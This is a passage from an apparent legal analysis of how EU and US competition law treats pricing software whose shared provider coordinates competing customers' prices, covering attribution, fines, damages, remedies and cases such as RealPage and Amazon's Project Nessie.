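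|---|---|---|---|
| The provider only | Probably no one | The provider | Probably no one, unless a court treats the provider and its unaware customers as one group |
| The provider and its customers | Both | The provider | Both, or whichever of them committed the abuse |
| The customers only | The customers, if they concerted | Possibly the provider, but a fine requires negligence | The customers |
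| No one | No one | Possibly the provider, but a fine requires negligence | Probably no one |

Customers can know more than the provider about the effects of self-learning pricing software. Two petrol stations might notice that the software keeps both their prices high and agree to keep using it, while the provider has never checked how it affects prices.

### Treating a customer's price as the provider's

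The provider itself writes the program and calculates the joint price, but the station sells the petrol. An authority that accuses the provider of imposing an unfair price on drivers may therefore need to rely on attribution, which means treating one undertaking's acts as another's. The leading Article 102 judgment on attribution concerned ice cream sales.

Unilever supplied Italian bars and beach resorts through 150 independent distributors, who required these outlets to buy all their individually packaged ice cream from Unilever. In 2017 Italy's competition authority fined only Unilever, about €60.7 million, because it considered Unilever and its distributors a single economic entity. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice when a producer is liable for the conduct of distributors it does not own.

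Under paragraph 33 of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Unilever Italia Mkt. Operations* (2023), distributors' acts may count as the producer's if the distributors did not adopt them independently and the acts belong to a policy "decided unilaterally by that producer and implemented through those distributors". An authority does not have to show that the producer runs the distributors' businesses in general. Clifford Chance's *The ECJ clarifies the imputation of liability and treatment of exclusivity* (2023) explains that the Court did not need to decide whether Unilever was vicariously liable, because a dominant supplier that effectively instructs its distributors commits the infringement itself.

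Automatic pricing fits most of this test well. The provider alone decided to maximize the stations' combined profit, and the stations carry out that policy without knowing it exists. In the Court's example, distributors had to use standard contracts they could not amend without the producer's consent. A station whose software changes the pump price directly has even less say over each price than those distributors had over their contracts, although it can switch the software off.

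The provider would object that Unilever's distributors sold Unilever's ice cream, whereas the stations sell their own petrol. The Court's answer refers only to a producer's distribution network, but its reasoning is broader. It reasoned that a dominant firm's special responsibility not to distort competition extends to conduct the firm delegates to others. The provider could reply that here the stations delegated to it, by hiring it to set their prices. That is true of pricing for each station's own profit, but no station asked for the joint pricing, so it is reasonable to treat that as the provider's policy alone.

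Attribution is much harder if the software only recommends prices. A manager who accepts a recommended price of 55 has made a decision, even if they wrongly believe that 55 is best for the station. The Court referred to "specific instructions" with which distributors were "required to comply", and misleading advice is not an instruction. A provider that expels stations for rejecting its prices is closer to Unilever. So is one whose software applies each price unless a manager intervenes within a few minutes, especially if the records show that managers almost never do.

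A provider could not avoid liability under Article 102 just by telling its customers about the coordination. The Court allowed an authority to hold Unilever solely liable for exclusivity clauses that its distributors knowingly asked bars to sign. It did so although it accepted that decisions within a distribution network normally fall under Article 101, because the parties accept them at least tacitly. Customers who knew about the coordination might also be liable, but under Article 101.

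The judgment helps an authority less with the rest of its case. Unilever was dominant on the market where its distributors sold, while the provider has no market position of its own in petrol. Attributing the price of 55 to the provider makes it the provider's act, but a court must still decide whether that act is an abuse.

### An infringement without fault, but no fine

Because abuse is an objective concept, an authority can order the provider to stop without proving intent. But under Article 23 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can fine the provider only if it infringed Article 102 "intentionally or negligently" (European Union, 2009, consolidated version).

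A provider that programmed its algorithm to maximise the stations' combined profit would struggle to argue that it did not know Article 102 applied. In *Schenker* (2013), a case about a cartel of Austrian freight forwarders, the Court of Justice held that a firm is at fault if it cannot be unaware that its conduct is anticompetitive. The firm need not know that the conduct is illegal, and a lawyer's mistaken advice does not excuse it. The provider would know that it had stopped two rivals from competing on price, even if its lawyers had advised that Article 102 did not apply.

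The novelty of the case could still reduce the fine. In 2001, the Commission fined Deutsche Post a symbolic €1,000 in a case about mail from the United Kingdom, because the law had been unclear. The first provider to lose a case about joint pricing might receive a similarly small fine.

Even the maximum fine may not deter a specialist provider. The Commission sets the fine according to the gravity and duration of the infringement, up to 10% of the undertaking's total turnover in the preceding business year. If half of a provider's turnover comes from the extra fees that joint pricing lets it charge, one year of those fees is five times the largest possible fine. The maximum fine is a stronger deterrent for a provider that belongs to a large software group, if the whole group counts as one undertaking. An authority that can also take away the profits, as Germany's did with Amazon, has a stronger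 deterrent than fines alone.

### When the software finds the joint price by itself

Dorner writes that when AI systems collude without being instructed to, both the legality of the collusion and the liability for it are "controversial to say the least". A shared provider's liability depends heavily on how it trained and tested the system.

Suppose the provider never mentions combined profit, but tests new versions of its software on whole towns and keeps whichever version earns its customers the most on average. A version that charges 55 at both stations earns each of them 2,025, compared with 1,800 at a price of 40, so the provider keeps it. If the provider had tested the same version at one station while the rival stayed at 40, that station would have sold only 30 units and earned 1,350, and the provider would have rejected the version. Testing on whole towns therefore selected for coordination,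 although no engineer asked for it.

This provider was probably negligent. Its business is pricing, it knew that the two stations compete, and it could have compared the two kinds of test. Brambilla suggests that failing to program effective limits on a system's ability to collude could itself amount to intent, awareness or at least recklessness. A provider seems reckless if it saw margins jump in every town where it served both stations and did not ask why, but not if it tested one station at a time, monitored the results and saw nothing unusual.

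Brambilla also compares an algorithm to an employee. A firm can be liable for an employee's acts even if its managers knew nothing about them. The comparison helps attribute the program's acts to the provider, which authorized it to set prices, but works less well for establishing fault. A court can attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but it would be hard to say what a pricing program knew. An authority would have to look for negligence among the people who designed, tested or supervised the program.

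A provider may have been careful when it released the software but negligent six months later, when it ignored the results. A fine should then cover only the later period. Brambilla warns that self-learning systems may be so opaque that no one can tell when collusion began. A provider's records would help, because they show which version set each price and when margins changed.

If the provider acted neither deliberately nor negligently, an authority could still try to establish an abuse and order changes. But even an objective concept of abuse requires conduct that departs from normal competition. A provider that carefully priced each station for its own profit may not have engaged in such conduct, in which case no one would be liable even though drivers overpaid.

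### Customers that keep the money

If the provider alone is dominant and commits the abuse, the stations have not infringed Article 102, even though they collect the whole overcharge. They hold no dominant position themselves, and buying the provider's software does not give them the provider's dominance.

In the two-seller example, each station sells 45 units at 15 more than the competitive price, so its drivers overpay 675 per period. The station also sells 15 fewer units, each of which would have earned it 30, so it loses 450. Its net gain is 225, which it shares with the provider through any increase in the fee. Drivers therefore overpay three times the combined gain of the station and the provider, not counting their loss from buying less petrol.

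An unaware station that keeps its 225 has received a windfall, and competition law gives drivers no claim to it. This is uncomfortable, but making the station liable for the full 675 would be worse, because a policy it knew nothing about would then cost it 450 more than it gained.

Collective dominance would bring the stations within Article 102. If a court held that all of them had taken part in the abuse, each would be an infringer, but an authority could not fine a station that had acted neither intentionally nor negligently. A station that has worked out what the software does and relies on it could no longer deny fault. Under *Irish Sugar*, the court could instead find that only the provider had committed the abuse.

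### Claims by drivers

Drivers can sue the provider without having a contract with it. *Directive 2014/104/EU* (2014) lets anyone harmed by an infringement of Article 101 or 102 claim compensation for actual loss and lost profit, plus interest, even if no authority has found an infringement. The high-cost station that loses 62 per period under joint pricing could also claim.

A business that passes on part of the overcharge can claim only for the rest. If a haulage firm pays 15 too much per unit and recovers 10 from its own customers, it has lost 5 on that unit, and those customers can try to claim the 10. In its summary of the Directive, the European Parliament describes this as a right for anyone who suffered the harm.

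Proving the claim is harder. A court may order the provider to disclose its program and records only if the driver can plausibly assert, from reasonably available facts, that the provider caused the harm. When joint pricing is hidden, the driver has few such facts. The Directive presumes that cartels cause harm, but it defines a cartel as coordination between competitors, so a driver who relies on the provider's own abuse cannot use that presumption.

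Most drivers would therefore have to wait for an authority to act. Once the Commission has found an infringement, national courts cannot contradict it, and drivers need to prove only that it caused them a loss and how much they lost. They should still be able to sue over a secret infringement, because the limitation period does not start until they know, or could reasonably know, of it. Their losses may still be too small to be worth a lawsuit. A driver who buys one unit per period loses 360 over 24 periods, and the Directive does not require Member States to let drivers sue as a group.

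#### Buyers from stations outside the software

Joint pricing can also raise prices at stations that do not use the software. In the example of a town where three of the four stations use the provider, the fourth charges about 41.9 instead of 40 because its rivals have become more expensive. Its drivers overpay by about 124 per period, compared with about 390 at each of the other three.

Umbrella pricing occurs when a cartel allows companies outside it to charge more. The Court of Justice considered it in *Kone* (2014), where a subsidiary of the Austrian railways had bought lifts from a company outside a lift cartel. The subsidiary claimed about €1.8 million, arguing that the cartel had allowed that company to raise its prices. Austrian law ruled out all such claims, but the Court held that EU law did not permit this. A buyer can claim if the cartel was liable to raise outsiders' prices in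 the circumstances of the market, and if its members could not ignore those circumstances.

*Kone* concerned Article 101, but the right to compensation helps make both articles effective, so the same rule should apply to an abuse of dominance. A pricing provider would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the effect, because its software tracks the fourth station's price and probably predicts how that station will respond. The drivers would find it hard to show how much of the extra 1.9 came from joint pricing and how much from other causes, such as a rise in the station's own costs.

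The Court went further in *Otis* (2019), about the same lift cartel. The province of Upper Austria had neither bought nor sold lifts, but it had given low-interest loans for building homes. It argued that the cartel had made the buildings more expensive and the loans larger, so that it lost the interest it could have earned on the extra money. The Court held that such a body can claim damages if it proves the loss. A city that pays part of its poorer tenants' rent could use the same argument against a provider that raised rents.

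#### One defendant for the whole loss

If the provider alone committed the abuse, it owes drivers the full 1,350 per period, although the most it could have gained from the two stations is 450. If several firms infringed the law through "joint behaviour", each is liable for all of the harm under the rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 11 Joint and several liability* (2014). Drivers could then collect the full amount from whichever firm could pay, and that firm would have to recover the other firms' shares itself.

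A small or medium-sized firm can escape this rule only if its market share was below 5% and full liability would ruin it. It would then owe compensation only to its own direct and indirect purchasers. Neither of the two stations would qualify, because each has half of the local petrol market. The exception therefore does not protect the small businesses that joint pricing is most likely to involve.

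Under collective dominance, courts in different Member States might disagree on whether a driver can claim compensation from an unaware station. The Directive lets Member States keep their own conditions for compensation, including fault, as long as these do not make claims excessively difficult. In any Member State, the station could argue that it did not engage in joint behaviour with a rival it had never dealt with.

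### Proposals for dividing the loss

Brambilla suggests strict, joint or vicarious liability for collusive software, but finds problems with each.

On strict product liability, she questions whether an algorithm is a product, what would make it defective and how a claimant could trace a price through an opaque system. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for overpaying, so drivers would need a new rule. That rule could simply define software as defective if it raised prices above those it would have set for each customer separately.

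She also fears that strict liability for every competition infringement would discourage innovation. That is a good reason not to impose it on suppliers of software that firms run separately, since those suppliers may be unable to predict how rival programs will react. The reason is weaker for a shared provider, which serves both stations and can test their pricing together.

If the provider and the stations are jointly liable, the damages must still be divided among them. Suppose joint pricing lets the provider charge each of the two stations 100 more, so that the provider gains 200 and each station still gains 125. Dividing the drivers' loss of 1,350 in proportion to those gains would cost the provider 600 and each station 375. A station that was unaware of the coordination would be 250 worse off than if it had never bought the software.

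A fairer rule would limit an unaware station's payment to its own gain. Each station would pay 125 and the provider would owe the remaining 1,100, so no station would profit or lose from the coordination. The practical objection is that the station and the drivers would first have to agree on what the station would have earned at competitive prices.

Brambilla discusses vicarious liability for firms that develop their own software. It would hold a station responsible for what the program did on its behalf, which makes sense when the station's own staff wrote and supervised the program. When an outside provider supplies the program, *VM Remonts* already limits the client's liability, and a stricter rule would put the risk on the party least able to inspect the software.

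The provider may also be unable to pay, because it would owe several times what it gained and a specialist company may have few assets besides its code. Brambilla proposes compulsory liability insurance for firms that use self-learning pricing software. Requiring the provider to buy insurance would protect drivers better, although it could make the provider less careful unless the premium depended on regular audits.

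### Orders against the provider

An order to change the software could help drivers sooner than a damages award. Under Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can order an infringer to stop and can impose any remedy that is proportionate and necessary to end the infringement. For deliberate joint pricing, the main order would be to price each station separately. The Commission could also require the provider to keep records of each version of the program, admit an independent monitor, and let customers leave without a penalty. RealPage accepted limits on its software in its settlement with the US Justice Department.

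The Commission could also make the provider tell its customers what it had done. The high-cost station would learn that it had a claim. The other stations would then risk liability under Article 101 if they kept using the software while the coordination continued.

Splitting the provider into two companies would be hard to justify. Changing the program is a less burdensome way to end the infringement, and after a split each new company might still serve both stations in a town.

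If the provider ignores the order, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. That may not be enough to make a provider comply if it earns half its turnover from joint pricing, though the Commission could also fine it again for continuing the infringement.

Investigations take years, so interim orders could save drivers a great deal of money. BEUC, the European consumer organization, wants the Commission to use them more (*Effective enforcement of antitrust proceedings*, 2025). The current test requires urgency, a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and evidence that an infringement is likely at first sight. The International Center for Law & Economics opposes making the orders easier to obtain, because they may stop beneficial conduct before anyone has proved an infringement.

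Joint pricing is a better candidate for interim measures than most conduct. The provider can keep its forecasts and customers while it prices each station separately, and it can resume joint pricing if it wins. The provider would argue that the harm is not irreparable because money can compensate drivers. That is true in principle, but few drivers will ever recover 360. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission expected Member States to agree on a revised Regulation no earlier than 2027.

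The provider might instead offer binding commitments under Article 9 of the Regulation. This would change the software faster, but the Commission would close the case without finding an infringement. Drivers seeking compensation for past losses would have to prove the abuse themselves.

The Commission would need a different order for self-learning software, because an order to price separately changes nothing if each copy of the program already aims only to maximise its customer's profit. The Commission could require the provider to test each new version at one station at a time before using it throughout a town. In the two-seller example, that test would have rejected the price of 55. The test might not catch programs that learn over several months to respond to each other's price cuts, so the provider would also have to compare margins in towns where it serves every station with margins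 in towns where it serves only one.

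## How United States law handles the same conduct

United States antitrust law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any "contract, combination, or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade. Section 2 prohibits monopolization, which means acquiring or keeping monopoly power by exclusionary conduct. A provider that secretly holds two petrol stations' prices at 55 has not agreed on those prices with either station, and it may not have excluded anyone.

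The Supreme Court regards part of this gap as deliberate. In *Copperweld* (1984) it explained that Congress had applied the Sherman Act to single firms only when they threaten to monopolize a market, because one firm's harmful conduct can be hard to distinguish from vigorous competition. By contrast, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 102 broadly in *Continental Can* to close a gap left by Article 101. Anyone who asks an American court to close the gap therefore starts with a weaker argument than they would have in the EU.

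### What counts as an agreement

In *Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court described an agreement under Section 1 as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Rivals who watch each other and charge the same price have not made that commitment, even if they all expect to profit.

Firms can join an unlawful agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed their films later. The letter listed all eight distributors as recipients. The Supreme Court held that knowing of the invitation to act together and going along with it was enough to make them part of a conspiracy. The travel agencies in *Eturas* that read the message about the discount cap were in a similar position, but customers of a provider that hides its joint pricing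 are not, because they have received no invitation.

Harrington distinguishes three ways a shared provider can cause harm. It may agree with its customers to fix prices, agree with them to exchange information, or act without their "request, approval, or knowledge". Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers the first two. Harrington argued in 2020 that a provider's decision about how to design its algorithm may not be an agreement. His economic model supports this, because in it the software weakens competition even when only one firm in the market uses it and there is no other user to conspire with.

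The software licence is a contract, so a plaintiff could challenge the licence itself, but would have to show that it restrains trade. Hotel guests in Las Vegas failed to show this.

### What courts have required of customers

#### Apartment rents

In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let renters proceed with a class action against RealPage and many of its landlord customers. He gave most weight to the allegation that each landlord had given RealPage confidential data, knowing that it would require the same from competitors and use all of the data to recommend rents. But he judged the scheme under the rule of reason, which weighs a restraint's harm against its benefits, partly because the landlords had not given RealPage full control of their pricing.

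A federal judge in Washington State went further in *Duffy v. Yardi* in December 2024. Yardi had allegedly advertised that landlords could earn higher rents by using software that drew on their competitors' data. The judge reasoned that landlords accepted an invitation to act together when they signed up, even if they never contacted each other. Although landlords could reject the recommended rents, he treated the alleged conspiracy as illegal in itself, without weighing any benefits.

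#### Hotel rooms

*Gibson v. Cendyn* concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed the same pricing software. Guests alleged that the software learned from many hotels' data. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2024, and she held that a software provider's use of its customers' data for research "does not plausibly suggest" that one customer can see another's confidential information (quoted in Harrington).

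The guests did not appeal against her ruling that they had failed to show an agreement among the hotels. They argued instead that the separate licences together harmed competition. In August 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument because nothing in the licences restricted how the hotels competed. Each hotel had bought a service that helped it set prices, and it remained free to ignore the advice.

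The guests' argument would be stronger if the software set prices automatically. The licence would then let the provider decide what the customer charges, so a court could not rely on the customer's freedom to ignore a recommendation. The provider would reply that the customer can switch the software off. The argument from automatic pricing is still the best way to bring unilateral coordination under Section 1, but the Ninth Circuit did not have to consider it.

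#### Evidence from the software

In a later ruling, *Mach v. Yardi*, a California state court decided for Yardi in 2025 without a full trial. The renters had started with a theory much like the one in *Duffy*, but the court ruled after evidence that included the source code disproved their central allegation, that the software used one landlord's confidential data to price another's apartments.

Inspecting the code of a provider that hides joint pricing would prove the coordination, but not that any customer had agreed to it.

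#### How far the rulings reach

| Ruling | What would connect the customers | A customer unaware of the joint pricing |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage class action (2023) | Knowingly contributing data to a shared pool | Could be liable if it knew about the pool |
| *Duffy v. Yardi* (2024) | Accepting an advertised invitation | Could be liable if the advertising promised higher prices through shared data |
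| *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) | A licence that restricts how customers compete | Probably not liable if it could reject the price |

The two apartment rulings could therefore apply to customers who know that rivals share data through the provider but do not know that it maximizes their combined profit. That makes Section 1 somewhat broader in practice than the Supreme Court's words suggest. Section 1 would still not cover a provider that coordinates prices using public data without disclosing that it does so.

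Harrington doubts that pooling data is good evidence of an agreement. Renters have argued that a landlord would share its data only if it knew its competitors were sharing theirs. He replies that a landlord which receives only a recommended rent can't work out a competitor's data from it. A landlord may also want to share its data whatever its competitors do, because the provider is better at using it. Better evidence would be that the provider had told each landlord that the software would raise rents above the competitive level, urged each one to follow the recommendations, and made clear that competitors were hearing the same.

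His criticism is convincing as economics and would weaken many cases against landlords. But it applies more to price-fixing claims than to information-exchange claims, because pooled data can influence competing rents even if no landlord sees the data.

### What Section 2 covers

Section 2 of the Sherman Act doesn't require an agreement, which makes it the closest American counterpart to Article 102. A plaintiff must prove that a firm has monopoly power and that it acquired or kept that power through anticompetitive conduct. Attempted monopolization requires less market power, but the plaintiff must also prove specific intent to monopolize.

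High prices alone do not infringe Section 2. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices is "not only not unlawful" but an important part of the free-market system, because the chance to charge them encourages risk-taking and innovation. American law has no equivalent of the unfair-price rule in Article 102(a). A court could accept that the pump price should be 40 rather than 55 and still find no monopolization.

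The reasoning in *Trinko* does not fit joint pricing well, because the extra 15 does not reward a better product. But a plaintiff must still identify exclusionary conduct, because the Court's rule does not depend on whether a particular high price encourages innovation.

*Trinko* also means that a firm that uses power in one market to gain an advantage in another infringes Section 2 only if it monopolizes the second market or comes dangerously close to doing so. The provider does not sell petrol or try to. Article 102 has no such requirement, as *Aéroports de Paris* shows.

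A plaintiff also cannot easily combine the stations' market shares, because American courts generally require one firm to hold monopoly power by itself under Section 2. Section 2 also prohibits conspiracies to monopolize, but that claim again requires proof of an agreement. In 1972, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a shared-monopoly case against the leading makers of breakfast cereal under a different statute, but dismissed it ten years later.

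### The government's case against RealPage

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. Their claims about agreements concerned rents, and their separate monopolization claims concerned competition between software companies.

#### Agreements to share data and align rents

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on the proposed settlement with RealPage, landlords unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through RealPage for use in setting rents. The data included new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The government also alleged that each landlord agreed with RealPage to use software designed to align competing landlords' pricing.

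Some of the software's rules favoured higher rents regardless of the forecast. The software would not recommend a rent below a floor that depended on competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. When a building reached its target occupancy for a type of apartment, another rule raised the recommended rent for that type.

The government alleged that both RealPage and the landlords knew that the software aligned rents, and that they described its effect as a rising tide lifting all ships. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to Defendant RealPage's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) calls the landlords "knowing and willing participants" and notes that RealPage's motion did not dispute that the complaint alleged joint action. RealPage argued instead that the alleged restraint was not unreasonable.

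The claim about alignment comes closest to unilateral coordination, because each landlord agreed with RealPage to use the software as RealPage had designed it. It would be hard to say that a landlord had agreed to align its rents if it didn't know what the software did. The government avoided that difficulty by alleging that the landlords understood the likely effect.

#### A monopoly in pricing software

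The monopolization claims concerned commercial revenue management software, which recommends rents for apartment buildings. The government alleged that RealPage, by its own estimate, held more than 80% of this market. RealPage put its share at 30%, arguing that the market also included landlords' own software and pricing by hand. The provider's share in the earlier petrol example also depended on how the market was defined, since it had 60% of licensed software but 18% of all stations.

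The government's reply is persuasive if the facts it alleged are true. It alleged that RealPage had raised one landlord's annual cost by 400% over five years, and that the landlord considered only another commercial product as a replacement. A second landlord had allegedly discussed helping to develop an alternative, but two years later that product held less than 0.5% of the market. If landlords could easily have returned to spreadsheets, RealPage would have struggled to raise its prices so much.

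The government also described how RealPage's confidential data kept rivals out. RealPage promoted its main product, AI Revenue Management, as software that used competitors' data, and compared products without such data to "a Ferrari without an engine". It promised that landlords would outperform the market by 2% to 7%. One rival could not persuade several customers to switch even by offering its software for free.

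The U.S. Department of Justice argued that RealPage had used the proceeds of its illegal agreements with landlords to protect its monopoly. In the government's view, a rival had to either break the law by making similar agreements or sell a product that landlords found less profitable.

#### Why the monopolization claim was not about rent

Higher rents helped explain why landlords stayed with RealPage, but the Section 2 claims did not rely on them as the harm. RealPage complained that the government was using different markets for different claims. The government answered that RealPage violated Section 1 by weakening competition between landlords in local rental markets, and violated Section 2 by using what it gained to exclude competitors from the national software market.

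The difference affects who can claim damages. Landlords that overpaid for software, or software companies that lost customers, could point to harm in the market RealPage had allegedly monopolized. Renters took no part in that market, so they would find it harder to show that their loss was the kind of injury Section 2 is meant to prevent, whereas they had a much more direct claim under Section 1.

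The government brought the monopolization claims only against RealPage, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) noted when it settled with Greystar, one of the largest landlords. It did not suggest that the landlords held a monopoly together.

The government's theory would also be hard to apply to a provider that acts alone, because the theory depends on illegal agreements that rivals cannot lawfully copy. If a provider collects its data lawfully and its customers have made no illegal agreement, rivals are free to collect similar data, and the provider's advantage may come only from serving more customers.

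A plaintiff might instead rely on deception. The U.S. Department of Justice cited cases in which courts had allowed monopolization claims based on misleading advertisers or making false promises about privacy. A provider could similarly mislead customers and win business from honest rivals if it told each station it would find that station's best price but instead maximized the stations' combined profit.

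That argument would address the provider's concealment, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that it harmed rival software companies, and such harm is plausible only where there are few sellers. The provider could also end the deception by telling its customers the truth. But if they then kept using the software, Section 1 might apply.

### What RealPage agreed to change

The Justice Department filed its proposed settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). The table lists the main terms and shows how each would affect a provider that coordinates rents without telling landlords.

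| Subject | What RealPage must do | Effect on hidden joint pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending rents | Stop using competing landlords' confidential data, with narrow exceptions | Stops joint pricing that relies on those data, but not on public rents |
| Training its models | Use only confidential data that are at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Makes the data less useful for setting current rents |
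| Local effects | Not use confidential data to identify effects within a state, or within the country for new models | Makes it harder to learn which buildings compete |
| Limits on rent changes | Let landlords set the limits, and apply them equally to increases and decreases | Removes a bias towards increases, but not a joint profit target |
| Accepting recommendations | Stop rewarding landlords for accepting them or making them hard to reject | Helps landlords who have a reason to reject them |
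| Inspection | Accept a monitor for three years and let the government inspect its code | Could reveal a joint profit target |

RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for confidential information and stop hosting discussions of their pricing strategies. If a building lacks two years of history, RealPage may still use old data from other buildings, but only from a different metropolitan area and only if the landlord has no comparable building of its own. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

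None of these terms directly prohibits software from maximizing several landlords' combined profit. The settlement mainly addresses the government's allegations, which concerned confidential data and particular features that pushed rents up, so it is not a complete model for dealing with unilateral coordination.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favours strong enforcement, made the related criticism that RealPage could still give competing landlords a common set of pricing rules. If the software recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, a landlord that expected its competitors to receive similar advice could safely raise its rents by 10%. Rents would then go up even though no one had used confidential data.

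The institute also found the term on recommending rents ambiguous. On one reading, RealPage could keep using data from any landlord that licensed its software, ignoring only data from outsiders. But the U.S. Department of Justice had explained that each recommendation must rely only on the landlord's own confidential data or on public data, which supports the stricter reading. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that government lawyers told the court in May 2026 that the settlement fully resolved their concerns.

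Law360's case page, *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*, reports that the judge approved the settlement later that month. The settlement ended the federal government's monopolization claims against RealPage without a trial.

### The landlords' settlements and the remaining claims

The Justice Department has also settled with landlords, filing proposed judgments against Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August 2025, LivCor in December 2025, Willow Bridge in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September 2026. The judge approved the Greystar judgment in March 2026, as Fowler (2026) reports in *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*.

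The most recent settlement shows how an authority can make customers check what their provider does. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, the company may not use outside pricing software that relies on other landlords' confidential data or was trained on data from outside Pinnacle. It must give the government 30 days' notice before switching to a new product and have the supplier certify that the product complies. Pinnacle also may not agree with a competing manager to use a particular product.

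A similar certificate could help with unilateral coordination, because a provider that lied in it would be easier to pursue for deception. To be useful, it would have to state whose profit the software maximizes. Pinnacle's certificate covers the software's data and some of its pricing limits.

Several states have settled separately with landlords. WSOC-TV reports that Greystar agreed to pay $7 million, and MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that LivCor agreed to pay the same amount in a settlement with nine states.

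The states' case against RealPage continued after the federal settlement. The states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the settlement left them nothing to litigate, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The states had joined the monopolization claims as well as the agreement claims, so their case could still produce a ruling on how Section 2 applies to a pricing provider.

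Renters have obtained more money than the states, through a class action in Tennessee against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. The court approved the settlements, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 cited in Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

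The class settlements also limit what other authorities can recover. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, a judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of four other states and Washington, D.C., could not seek damages for their residents but could seek civil fines and orders against RealPage and landlords.

These settlements have changed how a large part of the rental industry uses pricing software, but they offer little guidance on a provider that deceives its own customers.

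### Section 5 and Amazon's Project Nessie

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which only the FTC can enforce, prohibits "unfair methods of competition". It covers everything the Sherman Act prohibits and some other conduct. The FTC does not always have to prove an agreement or monopoly power, so Section 5 could apply to a provider with only a tenth of the market.

#### The claim against Amazon

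The FTC is testing this wider reach in its case against Amazon, which it brought with 17 states in September 2023. Part of the case concerns Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm that Amazon used for products it sold itself. The FTC alleges that Nessie predicted which products other online shops would reprice to match Amazon, raised Amazon's prices on those products, and kept them high once the other shops followed. According to the FTC, this brought Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit.

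Amazon says it stopped using Nessie years ago and that the program was meant to prevent automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. The FTC alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during its big sales events, when it expected more public attention, and switched it back on afterwards.

The FTC claims that Nessie is in itself an unfair method of competition, without alleging that Amazon had an agreement with the other shops. In September 2024, a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss this claim, but no court has yet found that Amazon's use of Nessie was illegal. The judge has since scheduled the trial for February 2027.

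The FTC would have a stronger argument against a provider that prices competitors jointly than against Amazon. Amazon controlled only its own prices and depended on other shops to follow. Those shops could have kept their prices low and taken Amazon's customers. If a provider's software sets both stations' prices, neither station can make that choice.

#### The main obstacle

The FTC lost an important case about unilateral conduct, *Ethyl*, in 1984. Four makers of petrol additives had each adopted practices, such as announcing price increases early, that made it easier for them to avoid competing on price. The FTC had not proved an agreement. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned the FTC's order because businesses need to know in advance what they may do. The court wanted evidence that a firm had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked an independent, legitimate reason for its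 conduct.

Deliberate joint pricing should meet that test. An engineer who programs a station's pricing software to maximize a rival's profit along with the station's own has chosen to weaken competition between the two stations, and the software does not need this feature to make forecasts. The FTC would have a much harder case if self-learning software had arrived at high prices while maximizing each station's profit separately.

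#### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 also prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC could accuse the provider of deceiving its customers if the provider promised each station the best price for that station. The FTC could also argue that joint pricing is unfair to drivers. For that claim, it would have to prove that the practice causes drivers substantial injury, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An overcharge of 1,350 per period in a town where both stations use the software fits those requirements well. But a court might suspect the FTC of using consumer-protection law to avoid the limits on antitrust law.

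Section 5 offers drivers little compensation because private plaintiffs cannot sue under it. The FTC usually obtains an order governing future conduct and generally cannot fine a company for its first use of an unfair method of competition. In *AMG Capital* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's most common method of recovering money for consumers. A provider could therefore keep most of what it earned before the order.

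### Where EU and US law differ

| Point | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Joint conduct | Article 101 covers agreements and concerted practices | Section 1 requires an agreement, which courts can infer from conduct |
| Customers who know nothing | Not liable unless they controlled the provider | Not liable for price fixing, though knowingly pooling data may be enough for some claims |
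| Power of a single firm | A sustained share of 50% normally shows dominance | Courts usually expect a considerably larger share for monopoly power |
| High prices alone | Can be an abuse if they are unfair | Lawful under Section 2 |
| Harm on a market where the firm does not compete | Can be an abuse | Not monopolization unless the firm also threatens to monopolize that market |
| Power held by several firms together | Article 102 recognizes collective dominance | Courts generally do not recognize a shared monopoly |
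| Conduct by one firm that is not dominant | No general EU prohibition | Section 5 may apply, but only the FTC can enforce it |
| Private damages | Compensation plus interest | Three times the loss under the Sherman Act, and none under Section 5 |

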